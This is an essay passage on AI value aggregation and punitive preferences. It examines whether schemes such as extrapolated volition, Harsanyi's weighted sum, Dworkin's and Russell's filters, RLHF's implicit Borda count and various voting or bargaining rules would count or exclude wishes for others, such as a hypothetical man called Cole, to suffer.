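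The questions also matched the theory only loosely. Respondents said whether fate is predetermined and how much choice and control they feel they have. A poor farmer who says he has little control over his life may still think murderers are to blame for their crimes. Respondents also said how essential it is to democracy that criminals are severely punished, but they were not asked why. Martin and colleagues treat these answers as support for retribution, but someone who believes in deterrence could give the same answer.

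Further reflection wouldn't necessarily lead people to stop believing in free will. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Only 11 percent leaned towards the view that there is no free will.

### Would a fanatic change his mind?

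Students and jurors mostly hold moderate views. Althaus and his co-authors worry more about ideological fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that some fanatics may endorse their values even on reflection. This could happen under Yudkowsky's method, because the AI is meant to imagine each person as closer to the person they wish they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more ruthless.

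The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described such a case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions of Jews, acknowledged that the killings could arouse pity in his men, but held that duty required them to overcome it. The AI predicts what Fred would want if he had less of the hatred he would like to lose. The same procedure could remove Himmler's pity.

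One reply is that extrapolation could require honest learning. The AI would predict what Himmler would want after studying the evidence, hearing his victims and answering the best objections, even if he would have refused to do any of this. Yudkowsky's proposal partly supports this reply, because it gives less weight to muddled wishes. He calls Fred's wishes muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty.

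But Yudkowsky also says that the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. A fanatic could reasonably complain that his opponents had designed the compulsory lessons. To apply them anyway, a designer must decide that honest inquiry matters more than the fanatic's own idea of self-improvement. That seems right to me as a matter of method, but a critic might say it seems right only because the designer already values inquiry and the fanatic does not.

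Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who share all of the group's morals but worry that they could ruin the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same AI. He wouldn't listen if they told him to obey the Qur'an, so they look for advice that would help anyone escape his own errors. They recommend something like extrapolation, expecting that everyone will eventually accept Islam. Fanatics who fear being wrong would therefore accept honest learning for their own reasons.

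It is unclear how many real fanatics are that cautious. In the six-country survey, people who thought nobody should ever doubt certain sources of absolute truth were somewhat more likely to want hell created.

Another reply is that many cruel views rest on factual errors. Some Tanzanian villagers kill elderly women after a failed harvest because they think the women caused it by witchcraft. The Nazis believed in a Jewish conspiracy that didn't exist. Somebody who wants unbelievers to burn because he thinks God commands it would lose that reason if he learned that God doesn't exist or doesn't command it.

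This reply works only if the error causes the cruelty. Fred's story about Steve was also false, but correcting it would leave Fred's hatred intact, and he could easily think of another story. Historical cases are probably mixed. A villager who sincerely fears witches may stop wanting to kill anyone once he understands what causes the weather, but a relative who wants one less person to feed may not. Religious error also can't explain every wish for hell, since that wish was about as common in the mostly atheist or agnostic Chinese sample as in several others.

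### Can an explanation discredit the desire for retribution?

People who have all the ordinary facts right might still give up the retributive attitude if they learned where it came from. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that people punish mainly out of anger, which evolved because punishing cheats helped groups to cooperate. People with that history would feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not they do, so Greene concludes that the feeling is no evidence that they do. He sees philosophical theories of desert as largely attempts to justify the feeling after the fact.

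The origin of an attitude does not by itself show that the attitude is mistaken. Parents love their children because evolution favoured parents who did, and few of them love their children less after learning this. Yudkowsky himself insists that a moral statement loses none of its force by having a physical explanation. To show that the desire for retribution is an error, Greene has to show that its cause had nothing to do with whether retribution is right.

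In *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987), the retributivist Michael Moore grants that resentment, fear and cruelty can distort our judgements of other people. So he asks readers to imagine that they had committed a terrible crime themselves, such as that of Richard Herrin, who killed his sleeping girlfriend with a hammer. Moore hopes that he would feel "guilty unto death" and think that he deserved to suffer, a judgement that can't come from resentment of somebody else. He thinks it would be condescending to hold himself to this standard but not other people.

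This is a strong answer to the charge of vindictiveness but a weaker one to Greene, because guilt probably evolved too. It leads people to repair relationships they have damaged. A guilty man could also conclude that he owes his victim's family an apology and a lifetime of help, without concluding that his suffering would be good in itself. Thoughtful people who know all these arguments still disagree, and idealised people might too. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI should keep options open where it can't predict what humanity will decide. That would count heavily against endless punishment, because it rules out a later decision to stop.

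### How far deliberation can stand in for idealisation

The longest of these courses lasted about 40 hours, while idealisation could mean decades of learning by someone more intelligent than anyone alive. Short experiments are reasonable evidence of how idealisation would change beliefs that facts can correct, such as whether prison reduces crime, but much weaker evidence of how it would change views about what offenders deserve. People who keep their views after a weekend might still change them over 50 years, and others who change their minds in a classroom may later change back.

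Professional philosophers are in one respect a better approximation of people who have reflected at length, since many have thought about such questions for years. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, about three quarters of respondents called capital punishment impermissible and fewer than a fifth called it permissible. Yet retributivism remains a leading philosophical theory of punishment. Long reflection may therefore be compatible with rejecting the harshest penalty while still believing in desert. But philosophers are unrepresentative of humanity. Many probably opposed the death penalty before they studied philosophy, and few are fanatics.

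The existing experiments also leave out the part of Yudkowsky's proposal that matters most for cruelty. Fred's hatred is excluded because he wishes he didn't have it, but none of these studies asked people whether they wished they were less punitive. Researchers could easily ask people who want hell created whether they are glad to feel that way, and whether they would take a safe pill that removed the feeling. They would need to recruit such people deliberately, because even if 11 percent of the population consistently wants an eternal hell, a class of 40 students would include only four or five of them.

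## Arguments for and against leaving punitive preferences out

Some people might still want others to suffer however much they learned and reflected. Someone designing an AI to act on people's combined preferences would then have to decide whether to count that wish or exclude it. Economists and philosophers debated excluding such preferences long before anyone proposed it for AI, partly because a theorem seems to rule out excluding any preferences.

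### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. It concerns utilities, which are numbers showing how much a person likes each outcome. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates utilities with a choice of fruit. Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for her and a coconut has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting an apple for certain and having a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6.

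The theorem has two assumptions. One is that each person's preferences, and the moral ranking of outcomes, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, a ranking covers every pair of prospects and never runs in a circle. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them ranks higher. And no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit.

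The other assumption, *Ex-Ante Pareto*, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that people compare the prospects before they know which outcome will occur.

Now add Bob, who also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and for whom a strawberry is worth 0.8. Compare two ways of tossing a coin:

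- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. If two coconuts have a moral value of 0, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. When only Ann's fruit changes, the moral ranking has to follow her preferences, so her part of the total is her utility times a fixed weight. The same goes for Bob:

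moral value = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility)

With weights of one half, the apple and the strawberry together are worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, but Ex-Ante Pareto requires them all to be positive, because a gain for one person that leaves nobody else worse off must count as an improvement.

Suppose that Bob also enjoys seeing Ann disappointed. This raises his utility just as a strawberry does, and the formula has no place for information about where utility comes from. (The coin-toss argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob, which fails if Bob's outcome includes her disappointment. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original version can do without this assumption, though the weights may no longer be unique.)

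Amartya Sen, another economist, objected to judging outcomes only by people's utilities. In his example, which Chang (2000) retells in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, a poor person has a utility of 4 and a rich person has 10. The government can tax the rich person to help the poor one, or let the poor person torture the rich one for fun. Either policy changes their utilities to 8 and 7, so anyone who looks only at utilities must call the two policies equally good, and both better than doing nothing.

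### Harsanyi's own exception

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi first replaces people's actual preferences with idealised ones, which he calls "true" preferences. He then excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if they are true in this sense. He argues that utilitarian duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

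Harsanyi also holds that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for him. Excluding sadistic preferences is consistent with this, because Harsanyi claims only that nobody owes the sadist help in satisfying them, not that cruelty is bad for the sadist.

The exclusion conflicts with Ex-Ante Pareto. Harsanyi cannot remove only the malice by giving the sadist a lower weight, because a weight multiplies all of a person's utility and would also discount the sadist's interest in food and safety. He has to replace the sadist's utilities with censored ones. Suppose two neighbours hate each other, and the council can repair both their roofs or neither. A dry house is worth 2 units to each of them, but the thought of the other getting wet is worth 3, so both prefer no repairs. After censoring, the repairs are worth 4 units in total and doing nothing is worth 0, so the censored sum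 is higher for the policy that both neighbours oppose.

Harsanyi can avoid the contradiction by applying the Pareto condition only to censored preferences. If these also obey the axioms, the theorem yields a weighted sum of censored utilities. But the theorem works equally well with the malice left in, so it doesn't help decide what to censor, and the case for censoring depends entirely on the argument about goodwill.

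The conflict with Pareto can arise for punishment even though the person facing it nearly always objects, because people can be unanimous *before* they know who will be punished. Suppose a million people consider building a machine to torment whoever turns out to be the worst among them. Knowing that it exists would give each of them 0.01 units of satisfaction. The victim would lose 5,000 units, and each person thinks he has a one-in-a-million chance of being that victim, an expected loss of 0.005. Everyone therefore favours the machine, and Ex-Ante Pareto requires building it unless punitive preferences are censored.

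Someone might reasonably refuse to accept even a tiny chance of endless torment in exchange for a slight satisfaction. This attitude violates the axiom that rules out infinitely bad outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply to a society of such people.

*Conscientious Sadism* (2021), a philosophy blog post, describes a case that challenges the argument from goodwill. In it, the majority are sadists who are also devoted utilitarians. They think their victim's suffering is bad, would rather have the same pleasure without it, and would each volunteer to be tortured if that gave the others enough pleasure. But they can only get the pleasure by torturing an unwilling innocent person. These sadists bear nobody any ill will, so Harsanyi's argument doesn't clearly exclude their pleasure. Anyone who still refuses to count it must object to its source rather than to the sadists' attitude towards the victim.

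Harsanyi never gave a test for malice. He credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with the broader idea that only legitimate interests deserve respect, and regretted that Nelson gave no clear way to recognise them. By 1992 he had adopted a different criterion. In a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he excludes from social utility all "external preferences", a category that comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

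### Preferences about what other people get

Dworkin calls a preference *personal* if it concerns what the person will enjoy and *external* if it concerns what others should get. A white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students for a personal reason, that it improves his own chances, or an external one, that he despises black people. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. If external preferences also counted, he argues, a black applicant's prospects would depend on how much other people respect him as well as on how many want the same place.

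He called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, because it disregards something people care about. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, because counting these preferences looks like counting twice only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count.

Dworkin has a better argument for leaving these preferences out. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, while a Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less. A utilitarian who helps satisfy the Nazi's wish is acting on a theory he must consider false. Chang thinks this is awkward rather than contradictory, since a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But the right policy would then depend partly on how popular various mistaken theories are. Dworkin's argument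 would also exclude wishes based on any political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories and retributivism.

John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that someone who enjoys discrimination or seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, because it depends on violating principles they would have accepted if they had chosen them without knowing their own place in society. He held that principles of justice come first and limit which satisfactions have any value. This rule treats retributivists better than Dworkin's does, because wanting a murderer to serve thirty years violates no principle of justice if that is a just sentence for murder.

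The political theorist Robert Goodin defends exclusion more generally in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He points out that if only utility matters, feeding a starving person is no different from indulging his sadism. He proposes "input filters", which leave out certain kinds of desire before anyone adds up the rest, and he looks for their justification in the reasons for adding up preferences at all. If the reason is that every person matters equally, it makes sense to ignore a preference that denies this. This argument works better against racial contempt than against a belief in desert, because a retributivist can say that the murderer matters as much as anyone else and that she would want the same sentence for any person who did what he did.

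### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen showed that the Pareto condition can conflict with individual rights even when nobody is especially cruel. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would get even more pleasure from Prude's discomfort at reading it.

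| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each man has the right to decide what he himself reads. Three comparisons follow:

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He wants to read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
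2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. He doesn't want to, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
3. If the choice is between the two readers, both men prefer that Prude read it. By the Pareto condition, "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it".

The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome society picks, another one is better.

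Sen concludes that we sometimes have to set aside the Pareto condition, because the unanimous preference in the last step comes from two people meddling in each other's business. The philosopher Allan Gibbard would instead let people trade their rights, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to. Sen replies that such a contract would be hard to enforce, and that on Gibbard's approach unanimous preferences always override rights. Chang sides with Gibbard, because a person's wish to meddle then overrides only his own right, and only when he cares more about meddling than about that right.

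Sen's and Gibbard's solutions usually give the same result for punishment, because a prisoner won't trade away his right not to be tortured so that strangers can feel satisfied. Either solution could therefore protect him without discarding anyone's preferences, provided that he keeps the right after his conviction. Dworkin recommends rights for a similar reason. Nobody can tell from a ballot which part of a vote is personal and which is external, so he would use rights to block decisions that external preferences probably produced.

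### Two proposals for AI

In *Human Compatible* (2019) and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for AI. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. A machine that strictly followed these principles would try to satisfy sadistic preferences too. Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) list nastiness among the difficulties that real humans present and give a remedy: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)".

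In a simple model, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus some number, *c*, times Bob's. The number is positive if she is fond of Bob and negative if she enjoys his misfortunes. When *c* is −0.5, an injury that lowers Bob's well-being by 10 units raises Alice's utility by 5. Russell's rule sets negative values of *c* to 0, so she gains nothing from the injury. It leaves positive values alone, so unlike Dworkin's rule it still counts love and friendship. Dworkin would object that this gives popular people extra weight. If a man has 100 friends, for each of whom *c* is 0.1, his well-being counts once for himself and ten times through them, while a friendless prisoner's counts only once.

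A retributivist wants murderers to be worse off, which looks like a negative *c* that applies only to murderers. The slides don't address whether a machine should set it to zero. In Noema's interview *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person "for no other good reason". Supporters of the death penalty think guilt is a good reason, so this doesn't settle their case either.

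As a more modest step, developers could filter out human feedback that might teach a model to be spiteful, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests. It mentions that an AI without spite could be easier for others to exploit, but as a possible drawback, not one that makes the idea harmful overall. In RLHF, though, a rater's choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater chose out of spite or principle.

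Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, arguing that combined human preferences are the wrong target altogether. Some of their examples are punitive. About 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in several Muslim-majority countries most people support penalties from Islamic law that include death for leaving the faith. An AI that faithfully represented these populations would have to endorse such practices.

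Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent at solving people's problems, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, AI could adapt to local customs and to genuine disagreements about values. They consider the objection that this is undemocratic, and reply that majorities have often supported discrimination. They also reject the charge that the limits are a product of Western culture, arguing that each has an external benchmark. For example, a statement's accuracy can be checked against reality, whereas there is no such test for attitudes to gender roles.

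The floor would deal well with punitive views that rest on false beliefs. An AI that kept to it wouldn't tell parents that beatings work if the evidence shows that they do harm. The floor would do much less about views on what people deserve. No external benchmark shows whether a murderer deserves to die, so by Kazeev and Phan's criterion this seems to be a genuine disagreement on which AI may follow local opinion. Their idea of lawfulness doesn't rule out cruelty either, since it mainly requires a state to apply its rules predictably and impartially, and a state could do that while torturing prisoners forever. Kazeev and Phan would keep other safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but those limits aren't among the four parts of the floor.

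### The retributivist's complaint

A retributivist who wants a murderer to serve thirty years accepts limits that malice lacks. She would free him if he proved innocent and release him when the thirty years were up. If she agrees with Michael Moore, she would accept the same sentence for herself if she had committed the murder. Yet Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, which she might consider a fitting response to a terrible wrong, and Dworkin would leave out her view without asking whether it is correct.

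The retributivist can also object that the procedure isn't neutral. Once a designer discards every preference about what a murderer deserves, the main preferences left are the murderer's wish to be free and other people's wish to be safe. The best sentence is then whatever balances these two, which is roughly Bentham's theory of punishment. The retributivist agreed to a method for combining everyone's views, but the designer had decided the main question against her before anyone answered the survey.

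A defender of exclusion can reply that moral judgements don't belong in a sum of preferences. A retributivist believes that a judge should punish a murderer even if nobody wants the punishment, so counting her belief as a preference misrepresents it. Chang quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to base his judgement about social welfare partly on Barry's. On this account, the people who write an AI's constitution should consider the retributivist's view as an argument about which principles to adopt.

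That seems the right way to treat a moral judgement, but it protects the retributivist only if the writers take her argument seriously. If hardly anyone at their company believes in retribution, she might have had more influence by having her preference counted along with everyone else's.

### Lost altruism and the power to exclude

A rule against all external preferences excludes kind ones too, so it would disregard both one citizen's wish for mercy for a dying murderer and another's wish that he die in prison. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts a similar rule in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* (1999). He would ignore both altruistic and malicious concern for others where it goes beyond a person's own welfare, to avoid counting the same welfare several times. A child's happiness already counts once, and adding her parents' wish for it would count it again.

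Leaving out moral preferences is a coherent position, but a strict version of it gives odd results. Chang considers environmentalists who recycle out of concern for others. If their moral satisfaction doesn't count, their recycling is wasted effort, and a planner has a reason to discourage it. Chang therefore ignores moral preferences only when people try to impose them on others, and respects them when people decide how to live themselves. Under this rule, a retributivist could refuse to be friends with a released murderer, but her wish for him to suffer would add nothing to the case for a longer sentence.

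Someone also has to decide which preferences are malicious. A government of the rich could dismiss demands for higher taxes as envy. Most oppressed people resent their oppressors, so their demands could be dismissed as malicious too. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, makes a related criticism of Harsanyi's plan to disregard choices that people seem to make rashly or when strongly excited. Heath considers the resulting theory inconsistent and a potential threat to freedom.

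The threat is more serious if one developer's hidden filter affects millions of people. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish their floor, with reasons, and let outsiders challenge it, which would be sensible for any filter. Defining the filter by what people ask for, rather than why they ask, would also help. A rule that discards only requests for endless suffering would be much harder to turn against tax campaigners, and a retributivist who believes in proportional punishment could support it.

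### When pleasure is pleasure

Classical utilitarians object to leaving punitive preferences out because they don't think any pleasure is bad in itself. Bentham wrote that even the pleasure of malice is good, considered on its own, though he also believed that punishment never gives onlookers enough pleasure to make up for the pain it causes. J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian, thought that sadism repels people only because sadists do harm. On this view, a sadist who is content to watch fake footage of suffering would be doing something good.

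R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, admits that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews should be satisfied if it is strong enough to outweigh all the suffering this causes, though he adds that no actual Nazi has ever had such an intense desire. But as Chang points out, the desires need not be intense if there are enough Nazis. Suppose that tormenting someone causes him 10,000 units of suffering and gives each spectator 0.01 units of pleasure. Just over a million spectators would then outweigh the victim. Counting malicious pleasure at a hundredth of its value raises the number to just over 100 million, still far fewer than the population of the United States. Discounting malicious pleasure therefore only makes the problem rarer, while excluding it completely or giving the victim a firm right removes the problem.

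### Four reasons for one sentence

Suppose four people say in a survey that a murderer should serve thirty years. One believes long sentences deter other killers, one thinks the murderer deserves it, one is afraid he will attack her, and one enjoys the thought of him in a cell. Each rule treats these four people differently.

| Rule | Deterrence | Desert | Fear | Enjoyment | What the rule needs besides the survey answers |
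|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | How strong each preference is |
| Bentham | Only the crimes actually prevented count | Any satisfaction counts | Relief counts | Pleasure counts | People's feelings, and whether the sentence deters |
| Harsanyi (1977) | Counts if she is right about deterrence | Disputed | Counts if the danger is real | Excluded | Motives and facts |
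| Dworkin | Counts only as a wish for her own safety | Excluded | Counts | Excluded | Motives |
| Rawls | Counts if the sentence is just | Counts if the sentence is just | Counts if the sentence is just | Gives no reason for the sentence | A theory of just punishment |
| Russell | Counts | Unclear | Counts | Excluded | Motives |
| Kazeev and Phan | Depends on the evidence | Left to local opinion, within the law | Depends on the evidence | No rule about motives | Facts and law |
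| Rights for the prisoner | Counts up to a limit | Counts up to a limit | Counts up to a limit | Counts up to a limit | A list of rights |

The survey recorded the same answer four times without the reasons behind it, so nobody can apply the rules of Harsanyi, Dworkin or Russell to it. Those reasons could easily change the outcome. If 60 people out of 100 support the sentence and 40 oppose it, discarding 25 malicious supporters leaves 35 in favor and 40 against. Dworkin's rule would also discard any opponents who simply feel sorry for the murderer, which could restore the majority in favor.

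Stated reasons are a poor guide to motives, so vignettes such as the island case and the prisoner who turns out to be innocent would work better than asking people for their reasons. Vignettes could also identify people who want punishment out of fear, since they should want it less once illness has made the murderer harmless.

This could work in a research study, where nothing depends on the answers, but it would be less reliable in a system that used the answers to decide whose preferences count. Anyone who knew the rule could keep their preference in the total by saying they were only worried about crime.

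## How much a punitive minority counts under different aggregation rules

If people can hide their motives, some punitive preferences will get past any filter. Their effect then depends on the preference aggregation rule, which is the method for combining many people's preferences into one decision. A minority that is powerless under one rule can get everything it wants under another.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. In a community of 100 people, 12 want a hated man called Cole to suffer forever. Cole is one of the 100, and the other 87 mildly object. An AI is able to carry out the punishment and will follow the community's combined preferences. (Twelve percent is roughly the share of Americans and Britons in the six-country survey who consistently wanted hell created, though for evil people in general rather than for one man.)

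| Rule | Does Cole suffer forever? | If Cole himself doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No, by 88 to 12 | No, by 87 to 12 |
| Weighted sum | Only if the 12 care enough to outweigh Cole and the 87 | Only if each supporter cares over seven times as much as each objector |
| Borda count | Usually not, but it depends on the other options | The same |
| One person, picked at random, decides | 12 percent chance | 12 percent chance |
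| Nash bargaining, with Cole free if talks fail | No | Only if the 12 can compensate the 87 |
| A veto for everyone, with Cole free at the start | No | No, if any objector uses the veto |
| Equal division of resources | Yes, if the 12 can get hold of him | Yes, if the 12 can get hold of him |
| A right that no vote can override | No | No, if the right covers him |

### Votes and package deals

In a majority vote, Cole's terror and a supporter's obsession make no difference, because each person has one vote. His safety therefore depends on the 87. If 39 of them came to favour the punishment even slightly, it would pass by 51 to 49. Mild objectors may also not bother to vote, and the 12 win if fewer than 12 opponents turn up.

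The 12 can also win by trading votes. Suppose the other 87 are split 44 to 43 over taxes and care more about taxes than about Cole. The 12 offer to support the 43 on taxes in return for their votes on Cole, and together they win both votes by 55 to 45. Deals like this are common in legislatures. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and backs several government bills in exchange for the one policy he cares about most. Ord points out that such deals can produce a combination of laws that everyone who made the deal prefers, but in this example that group doesn't include Cole.

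### Adding up gains and losses

Harsanyi's theorem recommends a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. With equal weights, the punishment wins if

12g > L + 87d,

where g is what each supporter gains, L is what Cole loses and d is what each objector loses. Suppose that d is 1 and L is 10,000. Each supporter would then have to gain more than about 840 units, so Cole is fairly safe. Almost all of his protection comes from L. Without it, g only has to exceed 7.25, and someone obsessed with Cole could easily care that much more than someone who mildly objects.

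The combined gains of many people can also outweigh Cole's own loss, as with the million spectators and the one victim. In a country of 100 million with the same proportions and still only one Cole, each supporter would have to gain only about 7.3 units.

Seth Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. This would help a punitive minority as much as it would help a minority desperate to stop a cruelty that most people barely notice.

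How strongly people feel is also hard to measure. Anyone can exaggerate, and some people refuse to trade certain values for anything, which amounts to infinite strength. If one supporter and one objector both feel that way about Cole, the sum is undefined unless the designer caps the strength of a preference.

The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes a common solution, which is to put everyone's utilities on a comparable scale before adding them. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for the worst thing the AI could do to a person to 1 for the best. The punishment might be worth 0.8 to a fanatic who cares about little else, while preventing it might be worth 0.05 to an ordinary objector who has many other concerns. Cole can lose at most 1, even though the punishment lasts forever. The 12 supporters then gain 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, while Cole and the 87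 objectors lose 1 + 87 × 0.05 = 5.35, so the total favors the punishment. The scale stops fanatics from claiming enormous gains, but it also shrinks Cole's enormous loss.

### RLHF as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard RLHF implicitly applies a voting rule when raters differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't capture. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score, so real systems only approximate the result.

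A Borda count gives little weight to extreme feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poor students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the poor ones. Cole is in the same position as the poor students, because his 10,000 units count no more than someone else's mild distaste. The fanatics' intensity is also given little weight, which helps him. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, so a developer can't fix this just by collecting more comparisons.

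With only two answers to compare, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. Adding more answers can change the winner. Suppose that one draft leaves Cole alone and another has him suffer forever. Seven further drafts propose the same punishment at a higher cost in taxes. Everyone prefers the cheap punishment to the expensive ones, but the 12 would accept even those rather than leave him alone. Each draft's score is proportional to the sum of the percentages who prefer it in its eight comparisons:

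- Leave Cole alone: 8 × 88 = 704
- Punish him cheaply: 12 + 7 × 100 = 712

The punishment wins, even though 88 percent of raters would rather leave Cole alone. With six expensive versions instead of seven, the punishment would have lost 612 to 616.

This example needs an unusual set of drafts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Borda count normally favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that divide people. But it also warns that language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and that the number of versions can affect the scores. Further training can then turn a small difference in scores into a large change in the model's behaviour. Some developers replace the raters' split on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland,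 which ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. Under Copeland, leaving Cole alone ranks first because it wins all eight of its comparisons.

Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose the 12 would rather leave Cole alone than pay higher taxes for an expensive punishment. If they say so, leaving him alone scores 88 + 7 × 100 = 788 and wins easily. If they pretend to prefer the expensive punishments, the score for leaving him alone drops to 704 and they get the cheap punishment. The 88 could prevent this by lying too, for instance by ranking the cheap punishment last.

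*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses random dictatorship, a rule under which one person is chosen at random and the community does what he wants. The rule gives nobody a reason to lie, but it gives Cole a 12 percent chance of suffering forever. One bad draw is enough, so if the community made a new draw every year, he would have only about an 8 percent chance of escaping for 20 years (0.88²⁰).

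Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate how widely opinions of an answer vary, so that developers can mark down divisive answers. They tested this on data that combined ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for their best cautious version. The same caution would count against tormenting Cole, but it could also count against telling students about Pell Grants, since a few users value that information highly and most don't want it.

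### Bargaining and vetoes

The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Nash bargaining, people choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over that outcome, and nobody has to accept a loss. If Cole stays free when talks fail, he will never agree to suffer forever. If he is excluded from the talks, the 12 only have to compensate the 87. Assuming money is worth the same to everyone, they can do this when 12g is greater than 87d, which is the same condition as in the weighted sum but without L.

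Now suppose that the 12 already hold Cole and will torment him if the talks fail. The others then have to buy his freedom for at least 12g, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that the outcome also depends on who has power and when people bargain. A poor supporter might drop his demand in exchange for a comfortable income, but the same offer may not tempt him once advanced technology has made him rich.

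Vetoes have a similar weakness. One commenter on the online essay about Harsanyi's theorem suggested that an AI should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Another objected that a kidnapper who enjoys owning a slave would be worse off if the slave went free, so the rule would keep the slave captive. If Cole is already suffering when everyone receives a veto, any one of the 12 can block his release.

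The reader who suggested the rule defended it as a matter of bargaining, arguing that people who expect to lose from an AI project have a reason to shut it down. This is a good practical argument, but a rule based on it protects people according to their power to stop the project, and the 12 may well have more of that power than Cole. A veto could also help the 12 if Cole is free, because they could block something everyone else needs, such as a vaccine, until the others hand him over.

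### Whose loss counts

Baum says that people have *standing* if the AI's designers include their values in the total. He argues that designers have to decide who has standing, and how to measure and combine their values, before the AI starts work. The AI can't decide these questions itself, because any procedure it used would already count some people and not others. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote through elections in which only men could vote.

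If Cole has no standing, L drops out of the sum. If the 87 are also indifferent, d is zero, and even the weakest wish for his suffering is enough to tip the sum against him. A majority vote doesn't protect him either, because the 87 have no reason to vote and the 12 win 12 to 0. With everyone else indifferent, even a minority of one in a thousand could prevail.

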